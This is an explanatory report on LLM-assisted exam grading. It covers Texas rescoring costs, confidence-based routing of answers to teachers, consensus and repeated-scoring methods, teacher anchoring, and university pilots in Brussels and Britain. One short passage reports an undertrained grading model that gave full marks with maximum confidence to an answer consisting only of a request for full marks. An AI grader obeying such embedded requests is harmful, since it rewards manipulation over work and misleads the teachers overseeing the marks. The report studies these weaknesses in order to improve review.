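The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on a second opinion. The district took the risk for them. Because it pays only for scores that stay the same, the average cost of each raised score is:

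cost per raised score = $50 × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of requests that succeed. At Dallas's 35 percent in 2025, each raised score cost about $93, and the district's total bill would have been about $176,000. At the statewide rate of 21 percent in 2026, each would cost about $190. Scoring an answer by hand in the first place is far cheaper. If it would cost an extra $20 million for the roughly 12 million answers that the engine scored alone in 2024, that is less than $2 an answer. An appeal needs more administration, but that probably doesn't make it 25 times as expensive.

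Districts also appeal because the commissioner can replace their elected boards after several years of poor ratings. The Austin Chronicle reported in May 2026 that the state had taken over four districts since October. In Arlington, the state rescored 4,300 tests and the district paid more than $170,000, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. At $50 per test, that implies about a fifth of the scores rose. Arlington's overall rating went from 76 to 77, but 38 of its schools got higher scores, and one elementary school went from an F to a D.

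More than 250 districts and charter networks requested rescoring in 2026, while Texas has about 1,200 districts. Some of the others had good reason not to. North East, in San Antonio, checked its students' scores and decided that requests wouldn't help the students or the district's ratings. But a district with less money or fewer staff may not be able to check, so its students keep scores that a richer district would have challenged. Texas doesn't rate schools on a curve, so one school's higher rating doesn't lower another's, but the ratings can still mislead parents who compare two schools when only one had its tests rescored.

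Texas now has a person rescore the essay of any student who is one point short of the next performance level, automatically and at no charge. A 2025 law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the state began with the December 2025 tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This helps students whose districts would never have appealed, and it focuses the extra reading on essays where one more point would change the student's performance level.

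It also makes the tests slightly easier to pass, because only students just below the passing score are rescored. A student who passed by one point because of a generous score keeps the pass. Students two points short don't qualify for an automatic rescore, even though an essay can easily gain two points on a second reading. At least one district used the money it saved on automatic rescores to send in those students' tests.

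## Sending only the uncertain answers to a teacher

Researchers are now testing LLM graders with the kind of routing that Texas uses for its scoring engine. The system scores each answer and estimates how likely that score is to be wrong. If the estimate is above a threshold, a person marks the answer. Otherwise the AI's mark stands and nobody reads the answer. In England this would break Ofqual's rules, because AI would be the sole marker of every answer it didn't send to a person.

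### Estimating which scores are wrong

One method uses the model's own probabilities. Software can work out how probable the model considers each possible mark, but these figures are often overconfident. Developers therefore calibrate them, which means adjusting them until about 80 percent of the marks given with 80 percent confidence are right. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027), in *CHiLLER*, describe a grading system from Stockholm University that does this with a standard formula:

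p(y) = exp(ℓ(y) / T) / Σ exp(ℓ(y′) / T)

Here ℓ(y) is the logarithm of the model's raw probability for the mark y, and the sum covers every possible mark. The developers choose T, the "temperature", by testing the system on answers that a teacher has marked. The system awards the mark with the highest p and uses that p as its confidence. Suppose the raw probabilities of 2, 1 and 0 marks are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With T = 2, they become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The answer still gets 2 marks, but the confidence falls from 90 to 69 percent.

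A teacher with an ordinary chatbot can't see these probabilities, but can have the model score the same answer several times:

certainty = runs that gave the most common score / all runs

If 14 of 20 runs give an answer 3 marks, the certainty is 0.70. Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, measure the spread of the scores with entropy instead:

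H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

Here pᵢ is the share of the n runs that gave result i. H is 0 when all the runs agree and 1 when they all differ. If five runs split three to two, H is 0.42. If they split three, one and one, H is 0.59, although three of the five runs gave the most common result in both cases.

Asking an LLM the same question several times doesn't always show which answers are likely to be wrong. In *SCOPE* (2026), LLMs voted five times on which text in each pair was better. In five of six tests, agreement among the votes separated right choices from wrong ones no better than chance. Five votes between two options can split in only three ways (5-0, 4-1 or 3-2), so they measure doubt only crudely. Collecting 20 scores on a longer scale may work better.

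The third method has several models mark the same answer and measures how far apart they are:

spread = standard deviation of the models' marks / marks available

If three models give 1 mark out of 1 and two give 0, the spread is 0.49. If all five agree, it is zero.

### CHiLLER: confidence on a data mining exam

Raikote and colleagues tested CHiLLER by replaying a master's-level data mining exam that a teacher had already marked. They set the threshold at 0.50 before the test, and the system sent 29 of 180 answers, or 16.1 percent, to the teacher. These included 9 of the 12 large errors, where the system's mark differed from the teacher's by at least two. A random selection of 29 answers would have included about two of the large errors.

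| Threshold | Answers sent | Large errors sent | All wrong marks sent | Accepted marks that were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 46 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 of 12 | 19 of 46 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 of 12 | 29 of 46 | 87% |

The capture rate for large errors is therefore 75 percent at the chosen threshold, but there were only 12 such errors, so the plausible range is about 47 to 91 percent. For all wrong marks, including those off by one, the published percentages imply a capture rate of only 41 percent. Some of the off-by-one differences may be ordinary disagreement that two teachers would have.

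The figure of 16.1 percent also leaves out most of the teacher's work. Of the exam's 976 answers, the developers used 657 with the teacher's marks to train the model for this exam and another 139 to calibrate it, which left 180 for the test. Counting the 29 that the system sent back, a teacher would have marked 825 answers, or 85 percent. The system would save more marking in a larger class, and a smaller training batch might be enough, but the test doesn't show how small it could be. The teacher can't reuse last year's calibration either, because the system was overconfident on the new exam when the developers tried this.

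An earlier system from the same group, *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), needed more review. It kept quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) at 0.80 or above on the answers it scored automatically, but these were only 35 to 65 percent of the answers, depending on the dataset.

### SURE: scoring every answer 20 times

*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested a repeated-scoring procedure called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation) on an Amsterdam programming course with 46 students and 130 questions. Three small OpenAI models scored each answer 20 times, from 0 to 1 in quarter-point steps. The most common score became the mark, and SURE flagged it for human review if its certainty was below 0.7. The researchers also pooled the three models' scores, which combines repetition with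 disagreement between models. They chose the threshold on the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

The test only simulated the review of flagged answers. Four of the researchers had already marked the students' work independently (one of them only part of it), and the simulation replaced each flagged score with one of theirs, picked at random. The simulated reviewers could therefore make mistakes, but the AI's score couldn't influence them.

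| Grader | Answers scored correctly | Average error on a 1-point question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano with review | 78% | −0.045 |
| GPT-5 nano with review | 87% | −0.037 |
| gpt-oss-20b with review | 89% | −0.027 |
| All three pooled, with review | 93% | −0.007 |
| Individual human graders | 91% to 95% | −0.039 to +0.016 |

The human figures are somewhat flattering, because the "correct" score was the one that most of these same graders had given.

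Each model on its own still gave too few points after review. An average loss of 0.045 points per question comes to nearly half a point on the Dutch ten-point scale. If a model is harsh in the same way every time, its low scores match and SURE doesn't flag them. After review, the pooled scores were close enough to the correct ones that the remaining gap could be due to chance. Pooling without review was much riskier, and in the worst case put a student's assignment grade 3.2 points below the lowest grade the human graders would have given. With review, the largest error was 0.4 points.

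This accuracy took more human work than using a single model. Pooling the scores would have saved 26 to 58 percent of marking time, depending on the assignment. The single models would sometimes have saved over 80 percent, partly because SURE left many of their errors unflagged.

Korthals and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored each answer seven times. Without review, it put 36 of the 46 students' course grades within the range of the human grades. Reviewing the flagged answers raised this to 40 students and still saved about 93 percent of marking time, because GPT-5's scores were so consistent that SURE flagged few answers. Pooling GPT-5 with two weaker models, Codestral 25.01 and Llama 3.3 70B, raised the number to 44 students but saved only about 40 percent of marking time. The weaker models were poor graders, but their disagreement exposed some mistakes that GPT-5 made consistently.

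The researchers suggest that models like GPT-5 might make human oversight of grading unnecessary. That seems premature, since the evidence comes from one small course. GPT-5 alone gave ten students grades outside the range of the human grades, though none by more than 0.6 points.

### Durham: disagreement between five models

Yeadon and colleagues propose sending a person the answers on which their five models disagree most. The models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions without being given solutions. The 20 percent of answers with the most disagreement contained 59 percent of the total marking error. If a person marked these, the models' average error on the rest would be 6.5 percent of the available marks, compared with 12.7 percent on all the answers. The 5 percent of answers with the most disagreement contained 19 percent of the error.

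The method depends on each question having one right answer, because then two models that disagree can't both be right. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the size of their error was 0.85 on the school and textbook questions and 0.40 on the university exam questions. On scientific plots it was 0.13, and sending the most disputed plots to a person worked no better than sending random ones. On essays it was −0.28, so the method would do worse than a random sample. Departments that want to spend less time marking essays therefore can't rely on it to find the wrong marks.

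### Confident errors

Sending only the uncertain answers to a teacher misses an error whenever the system is confident in the wrong mark. Regrading an answer to see whether the mark changes gives almost no warning of errors with a model like Gemini 3 Flash, which repeated its own mark 99 percent of the time in the Cambridge-led test. Comparing marks from different models misses any mistake they all make.

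On 22 of the Durham school and textbook questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the human markers had given zero, or the reverse. The models' marks for these answers have a spread of zero, so these answers would be the last ones sent to a person. They make up 2 percent of the answers but about 15 percent of the total error, because each mark was off by the full amount. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer left out the air pressure above the water, so it was about a seventh of the right value, but it was plausible and had the right units, and every model accepted it.

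Giving the models the correct solutions reduced the cases of undeserved full marks from 13 to 2. However, the cases in which all five models wrongly gave zero rose from 9 to 12, perhaps because having a written solution made them stricter about matching its exact form. One answer gave 9.361 yards where the solution had 9.4, and all five marked it wrong.

A badly worded rubric can also make a model repeat an error. In the Amsterdam course, a rubric took off a point if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that you can't divide by 0. The model wrongly scored 45 percent of the answers to that question. After the researchers reworded the rubric, the error rate in new tests was 14 percent, though those tests used different models. Correcting the rubric helps every student, including those whose wrong scores would not have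 been sent to a teacher.

Students might also exploit a confident grader. When Raikote and colleagues gave an undertrained version of their model an answer that was just a request for full marks, the model awarded full marks with maximum confidence.

### What happens to the errors that reach a teacher

The teacher still has to correct the errors that reach them. Yeadon and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would always mark correctly, while the CHiLLER test counted the errors that would reach the teacher but did not measure whether the teacher would correct them.

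*Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) tested real reviewers, 14 primary school mathematics teachers in Singapore who each graded 32 answers. Teachers could mark each answer alone or look at the AI's mark, which came with an explanation and a tag for high or low confidence. The table covers only the AI marks that teachers chose to look at.

| Explanation | Confidence tag | Wrong AI marks changed | Right AI marks changed |
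|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 57% | 5% |
| Step by step | Low | 62% | 14% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 13% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 36% |

The low-confidence tag led teachers to change slightly more of the wrong marks but many more of the right ones. It seems to have made them more willing to overrule the AI without making them better at judging when to do so. One teacher accepted marks that came with step-by-step explanations because the AI was using the correct rubric, though it could still have applied the rubric incorrectly.

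The real correction rates may be lower, because the study counted a wrong mark as changed even if the teacher's new mark was also wrong. The researchers also balanced the questions the AI had marked correctly with those it had marked incorrectly. This made wrong marks much more common than in ordinary use, which probably kept the teachers alert. Each percentage comes from a few dozen marks at most. Geniebook, an education company that employed the teachers and two of the three researchers, funded the study.

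A correction rate of 60 percent is within this range. Suppose an exam has 100 large errors and the system captures 75 percent of them, as CHiLLER did. The teacher sees 75 errors and corrects 45. The other 30 remain, along with the 25 that the teacher never saw, so 55 students still have a badly wrong mark. In general:

share of errors left = 1 − capture rate × correction rate

Raising CHiLLER's threshold to 0.60 would increase the capture rate to 92 percent and leave 45 errors, but the teacher would have to read nearly twice as many answers. Raising the correction rate to 80 percent at the original threshold would leave 40 errors without sending the teacher any more answers.

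One way to raise the correction rate is to hide the AI's mark until the teacher has marked the answer, as Texas does with its human scorers. CHiLLER instead shows the teacher its proposed mark, the words that most influenced that mark and a draft comment, all of which could bias the teacher's judgement towards the AI's. Hiding them would add little time, because the teacher has to read the routed answers carefully anyway.

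### Setting the threshold

Korthals and colleagues tuned their thresholds to maximise a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of wrong scores flagged, FP the number of right scores flagged, and FN the number of wrong scores missed. F1 gives equal weight to missed errors and unnecessary checks. That may be reasonable for a weekly quiz, but in a final exam an unnecessary check takes a few minutes of a teacher's time, while a missed error could lower a student's degree class.

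If the confidence values are well calibrated, a school can set the threshold by deciding how much worse a wrong mark is than an unnecessary check. If it is ten times worse, the system should send a teacher every answer with less than 90 percent confidence, assuming that the teacher will correct any wrong mark. By the same reasoning, CHiLLER's threshold of 0.50 would be right if a wrong mark were only twice as bad as an unnecessary check. At that threshold, the system accepts some marks that have an estimated chance of almost 50 percent of being wrong, though many of the errors would be of only one mark.

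A threshold that works for one model can fail for another. The 0.7 threshold that suited the pooled scores in Amsterdam was too low for the single models. LLM confidence values also tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so a threshold in the middle may send hardly any answers to the teacher. A school without enough marked answers to tune a threshold could use one of the simpler rules Korthals and colleagues suggest, such as regrading the least certain fifth of the answers, or every answer whose repeated scores differ at all. The first rule fixes the teacher's workload in advance. The second sends more answers when the model has trouble grading consistently, but very few if it almost always gives the same score.

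### Whether some students get more review

Routing could unintentionally treat groups of students differently. An unusual writing style might make a model less certain, so more work by non-native speakers would go to a teacher. These students would get more protection from AI errors but might wait longer for their marks. The opposite could also happen. If a model consistently takes points off for informal language, its marks for students who write that way will have high confidence scores, and the teacher won't see them.

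There is little evidence on how often either happens. Korthals and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in their small course, but they call for research on whether flagging is biased. To check for bias, people would have to mark a random sample of each group's answers, including answers the system had accepted. Comparing how often the system sends each group's answers to a teacher isn't enough, because it could send a tenth of each group's answers and still catch 80 percent of the errors in one group and 40 percent in the other.

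### Random checks and planted errors

Random checks also show how many confident errors get through. At CHiLLER's chosen threshold, 3 of the 151 accepted marks (2 percent) were large errors. In a big exam with the same rate, a person who marked 150 random accepted answers would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one large error. The sample could also reveal a pattern, such as a rubric the model keeps misreading. The person should mark these answers without seeing the AI's marks, and preferably without knowing which ones the system was sure about.

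A random sample does not measure how well teachers review the answers sent to them, but a school can test this by planting wrong marks among those answers. It can also include some correct marks to identify a teacher who changes every mark. The planted marks can go on old scripts so that no current student ends up with one.

The planted marks have to resemble the AI's real errors, because a teacher who notices a zero on an excellent essay may still accept a 63 on an essay worth 72. The school also needs enough planted marks. If a teacher corrects 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 percent. If 60 of 100 are corrected, the range narrows to about 50 to 69 percent. A department would usually have to combine several teachers' results to get a sample that large.

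Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, if the reviewers know that some marks are deliberately wrong. Uma and colleagues recommend exercises in which teachers find AI grading errors, much as pilots practise for autopilot failures, but they haven't tested whether the exercises improve later reviewing.

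## University courses in which a person checks every script

When a person checks every script, every AI error in principle reaches a reader. This includes errors the AI made with high confidence, which can go out unread when software decides which answers need a reader. The outcome then depends on how many errors the reader corrects. The AI reduces work only if the reader finishes sooner than someone marking without it.

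A team in Brussels timed its graders with and without an LLM's help, and a year-long British pilot gathered accounts from staff at 38 colleges and universities. Neither study counted the errors that reviewers missed.

### Brussels: handwritten mathematics tests

*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes six 10-minute tests, each with two exercises, in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Together, the tests could add at most one point to a final exam mark out of 20, so a wrong grade did little harm.

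Students wrote their answers in boxes on a standard sheet. Software scanned the sheets, cut out the boxes and removed anything that identified the student. GPT-5.1 received each answer as an image, along with the question, a worked solution and a grading key, and graded it five separate times, each time out of 10. A human grader saw the answer, the five scores, the model's reasons and a warning if the scores differed a lot. The highest score was the provisional grade, which the grader accepted or overruled.

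The grading keys needed more rewriting than anything else. An early key for a question about limits gave 4 of the 10 points for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. It also tended to give full marks to incomplete solutions that contained an expression resembling the final answer. The team therefore split each solution into small steps worth 2 or 3 points, listed other methods students might use, and told the model to ignore steps that didn't follow from sound reasoning.

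The team used the highest score to protect students from marks that were too low, but this makes marks that are too high more likely. If a single run were too generous 4 percent of the time and the runs were independent, the highest of five scores would be too generous 18 percent of the time. The real increase was probably smaller, because a model often repeats its mistakes. Still, when the highest score fell outside the range of the two human grades, it was usually above both.

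The warnings about inconsistent scores were little help because the team found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from grading errors. People therefore had to check every answer.

### How much time the graders saved

Six experienced graders took part in a timed comparison. Each graded 30 answers to each of two questions, by hand and with the AI's help, after practising on 15 other answers. Half of the comparisons started with each method. Grading with the AI took 23.3 percent less time on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 40.5 percent. (The paper's introduction gives the saving as 16 percent.)

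The graders worked in two rounds, grading one question in each, and nearly all of the time saved was in the second round. The table gives the average time per answer, calculated from the paper's raw timings.

| Round | By hand | With the AI's help | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 seconds | 32 seconds | −3% |
| Second | 32 seconds | 20 seconds | −37% |

Two graders were slower with the AI in the first round, but all six were faster with it in the second. Their speed by hand didn't change, so they hadn't simply become quicker at grading. They may have learned to use the AI's reports efficiently, or the second set of questions may have suited the AI better. They may also have started to trust the AI and saved some of the time by checking it less carefully. The timings can't show which of these explanations is right.

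The comparison also leaves out the time spent writing keys, scanning sheets and checking student numbers that the software might have misread. At the second-round speed, the AI saves 12 seconds per answer, or four hours in a course with 100 students and 12 questions. If writing and testing each key took an extra 20 minutes, that would use up the four hours. A lecturer who reused the questions the next year would keep more of the saving.

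### Whether the graders caught the errors

When two people graded by hand, their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the six questions. When they graded with the AI's help, their QWK with the AI ranged from 0.50 to 0.91. On three questions, both graders agreed more closely with the AI than they had with each other by hand.

The graders' agreement with the AI is weak evidence that the grades were right, because they could see its score. A grader who approved every score without reading the script would have agreed with the AI almost perfectly. The grades given by hand are a fairer test. They typically differed from the AI's by one point out of 10, about as much as two people's grades differed from each other.

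The lowest figure, 0.50, came from a question on which both graders required a step that the key didn't mention. The model had followed the key, so this omission caused at least part of the disagreement.

In about 3 percent of the comparisons between a person and the AI, their scores differed by more than any two people's scores did. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the model inventing things or misreading instructions, and conclude that human checking "effectively contained" its errors. The gaps don't establish this, because a wrong score that a grader accepts leaves no gap, just as a correct score does.

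Even a large gap between a grader's score and the AI's doesn't prove that the grader corrected anything, because the study measured the gap from the median of the AI's five scores, while graders saw the highest as the provisional grade. If the AI scores an answer 3, 3, 3, 4 and 9, a grader who accepts the 9 is six points from the median and appears to have overruled the AI.

The paper doesn't report how often the reviewing grader changed a provisional AI grade that was clearly wrong. To measure this correction rate, the team would have had to identify the wrong grades by comparing the AI's grades with those of people who hadn't seen them.

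Vanhoyweghen and colleagues report signs of anchoring. When graders could see the AI's score, the typical gap between their grade and the AI's became smaller, though the average gap hardly changed. The researchers welcome this as a stabilising influence, and several graders said they felt more consistent and confident. Students benefit if two graders stop disagreeing about the same answer. But anchoring on a wrong score would also make graders feel consistent, so their confidence isn't evidence of accuracy.

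### The Jisc pilot in 38 colleges and universities

Jisc, a non-profit organisation that provides digital services to British universities and colleges, ran its pilot from September 2025 to August 2026. Some participants used products made for education (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic), and others set up assistants in general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. One of Jisc's few rules was that a person had to oversee any AI marking or feedback.

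Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes two problems with having a person check every script. The first is "unintentional steering", in which the AI's feedback influences lecturers who should be reviewing it critically. If the draft looks like a complete evaluation, they have little reason to form their own. The second is that lecturers may only glance over the work and the feedback before clicking "next".

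Jisc doesn't put the second problem, lecturers only glancing at the AI's feedback, down to laziness. The participants were using AI to reduce their workload, which is why the university bought the software, and that only works if they can trust its output to some extent. If they have to study the student's work and the AI's feedback closely, they might as well do the marking themselves.

One answer is to stop expecting AI to save time. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI, said that it may instead let academics "do more with the same", giving students richer and faster feedback for the same effort. This may well benefit students, but it won't help a department that has already cut its marking hours.

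Participants' experience of workload was mixed. Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) reports that some institutions used the time they saved to set extra practice exercises. Jisc's *AI in marking and feedback pilot* (2025), written a few months into the project, mentions the effort of setting up the tools, training staff and getting used to new platforms. Schoolteachers' experience has been similar. Kenney's *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (2026) describes a study in which half of the teachers found that AI lightened their workload, but only a third worked fewer hours. One in ten said it had added to their workload.

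Jisc advises institutions to start with formative work, where students get comments while they can still use them and no final grade depends on the AI. It still wants a person to review the comments, since they can mislead students.

Jisc published its final report on 3 November 2026. According to Student Voice AI's *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), the report found AI most useful for limited tasks, such as expanding a lecturer's notes and structuring feedback, with the lecturer still making the judgements. Student Voice AI, which sells software for analysing student comments, gives no figures for time saved or errors caught.

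The pilot couldn't easily have produced such figures, because its insights came from group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. TeacherMatic (2026), one of the suppliers, says the pilot "was not a controlled experiment". Participants couldn't report errors they had missed, so a lecturer who glanced at 100 drafts and found nothing wrong would honestly describe the AI as reliable. Steering is also hard to notice in oneself, so the lecturers who mentioned it may have been more alert to it than the rest.

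The accounts are still useful because they show how the safeguard fails in ordinary work, which the Brussels timings don't. But a university can't use them to work out how often it fails.

### Four ways to divide the work

A lecturer doesn't have to start from the AI's mark. The table shows roughly how long some other arrangements would take a lecturer with 120 essays who spends 10 minutes reading and judging each one and five writing comments. The estimates allow two minutes to check an AI draft and one to note an initial judgement, and have an AI second marker sending a fifth of the essays back for another reading. All these figures are illustrative.

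| Arrangement | Minutes per essay | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer marks without AI | 15 | 30 hours |
| Lecturer notes a judgement, then sees the AI's draft | 13 | 26 hours |
| Lecturer sees the AI's draft, then reads the whole essay | 12 | 24 hours |
| Lecturer glances at the essay and the draft | 3 | 6 hours |
| Lecturer marks, AI is the second marker | 17 | 34 hours |
| Lecturer marks, a colleague rereads every essay | 25 | 50 hours |

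On these assumptions, a lecturer who reads the essays properly loses only two hours by noting a judgement first. Most of the time saved comes from not reading them, and Copeland points out that students then lose the instructor's expertise, one of the main things they came to university for.

Jisc recommends "dual marking", in which the lecturer reads the work and makes notes on its overall quality and a few standout features before opening the AI's draft feedback. The lecturer then sends the AI those notes, along with notes on the draft, and the AI writes a second draft. The AI checks the work against each criterion and does most of the writing. Reading a second draft would take perhaps another two minutes per essay, which would cancel the two-minute saving over marking without AI.

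Support for dual marking comes from participants who found that it worked for them. The evaluators in Ghana, who scored first, deferred less than the Greek teachers, but the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither directly compared the two orders.

The note probably has to include a mark, because a lecturer who has written only "well organised, thin on evidence" could accept either a 58 or a 68 without contradicting it. If the lecturer had also written "68", they would have to decide whether to change it before accepting a 58.

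When the lecturer only checks the feedback, the result depends heavily on what the software presents. Jisc contrasts chatbots with Graide, which doesn't use an LLM. Graide looks for features that a new answer shares with answers the lecturer has already commented on, and suggests the same comments. The lecturer then checks that each suggestion fits. This bases the feedback on the lecturer's own earlier judgements, but it could also repeat an earlier mistake across the class. A hurried lecturer can also approve a suggestion from Graide as quickly as one from a chatbot.

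### AI as the second marker

When AI is the second marker, the lecturer marks everything first and the AI looks for marks that may be wrong. An AI error then does harm only if the lecturer changes a correct mark because of it. ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge programme behind OPRAISE, describes this use as a "second pair of eyes".

*Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025), a study from Lingnan University in Hong Kong, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 70 handwritten exams with six essay questions. The instructor had graded four of the questions, and two teaching assistants had graded one each. The models transcribed photographs of the answers and then scored them. Their scores correlated strongly with the human ones, especially when the prompt included a template answer. Because discrepancies remained, the researchers similarly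 recommend using GPT to flag inconsistent grades for review rather than to replace the human grader.

Strong correlation makes this plausible but doesn't show that the flagged grades were wrong. Only one person graded each question, so when GPT disagreed, there was no second human grade to compare. To test the idea, independent graders would have to regrade the flagged answers and some unflagged ones, to see whether the original grader made more mistakes in the flagged group.

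A university should also correct for the AI's overall leniency or harshness before it flags any essays. If the AI marks everyone six points too low, a rule that flags differences of five points or more will flag nearly every essay the lecturer marked correctly. Subtracting the average difference first would fix this, but not the score compression that causes false flags on very good and very weak work.

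This arrangement saves time only where a second person would otherwise mark the work. In the table, it takes 16 hours less than having a colleague reread every essay, but four hours more than having one marker. The colleague could also catch errors that the lecturer and the AI share.

### Answering the model's questions about the rubric

The Brussels team improved its grading keys by trial and error. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic approach, GradeHITL, in which the model generates questions about the rubric for a person to answer. GradeHITL builds on GradeOpt, an earlier system that rewrites the grading instructions without human help.

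GradeHITL starts with answers that experts have already scored. GPT-4o grades them and generates questions about the rubric, such as what a technical term means or whether a phrase in an answer meets a criterion. An expert answers the questions that arose from the model's lowest-confidence grades, and another LLM answers the rest. The system keeps the exchanges that lead to correct grades on test answers and uses them to add explanatory rules to the rubric, leaving the experts' original wording unchanged.

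Li, Chu and colleagues tested it on 1,376 answers to six questions from a study of teachers' knowledge of mathematics teaching. Each answer could get one of three scores.

| Method | Average accuracy over the six questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | 62% |
| GradeOpt, no human answers | 80% |
| GradeHITL, with human and LLM answers | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from the automatic rewriting. GradeHITL was more accurate than GradeOpt on all six questions, by 2 to 4 percentage points, but each test set had only about 46 answers, so a gain of 2 points means about one more answer scored correctly. Its QWK was the same as GradeOpt's on one question and slightly lower on another. An LLM answered some of the questions the model generated, so the expert's contribution is also unclear.

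The study didn't measure the expert's time, but answering questions would take less of it than scoring answers. The system needed about 180 expert-scored answers for each question. A lecturer with 120 students would mark the whole class before reaching that number, so the full procedure makes sense only for very large courses or questions reused every year.

A simpler version takes much less work. A lecturer can mark ten answers, ask a chatbot to identify unclear parts of the rubric, and clarify them before the chatbot marks the rest. Participants in the British pilot also found that explicit criteria produced more accurate and consistent output, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. The amount of work depends on the number of questions, not the number of students, and it prevents errors that a reviewer might miss. Somebody still has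 to check the marks, because a model can misread an answer even when the rubric is clear.

### From short mathematics answers to essays

The Brussels tests were close to ideal for human checking because the grader could see the whole answer at once and decide in about half a minute whether each step was there. If the AI said that a student had cancelled a common factor, the grader could look for that line. But if the AI praises an essay for "a sustained critical argument", no single line can confirm it, and the marker may have to read 1,500 words to check.

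The time saving may not carry over to essays either. The AI helps find where the points were earned in a short answer, and the grader can confirm it at a glance. But a lecturer who is supposed to reach an independent judgement of an essay still has to read it. A 37 percent saving on an essay that takes 15 minutes to mark would be five and a half minutes. That is slightly more than the lecturer in the table spends writing comments, so the lecturer would have to read less of the essay to save that much.

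Errors are also easier to see in mathematics than in essays. A grader who looks at the working will notice straight away that an answer worth 3 was given a 9, but usually won't notice that an essay's mark is too close to the middle of the scale. Adding small steps to the answer key helps less for essays, because an essay can include every expected point and still be badly argued.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues expect their method to suit other short, structured tasks, such as programming exercises done on paper in class, but leave open whether it would work without a tightly defined rubric.
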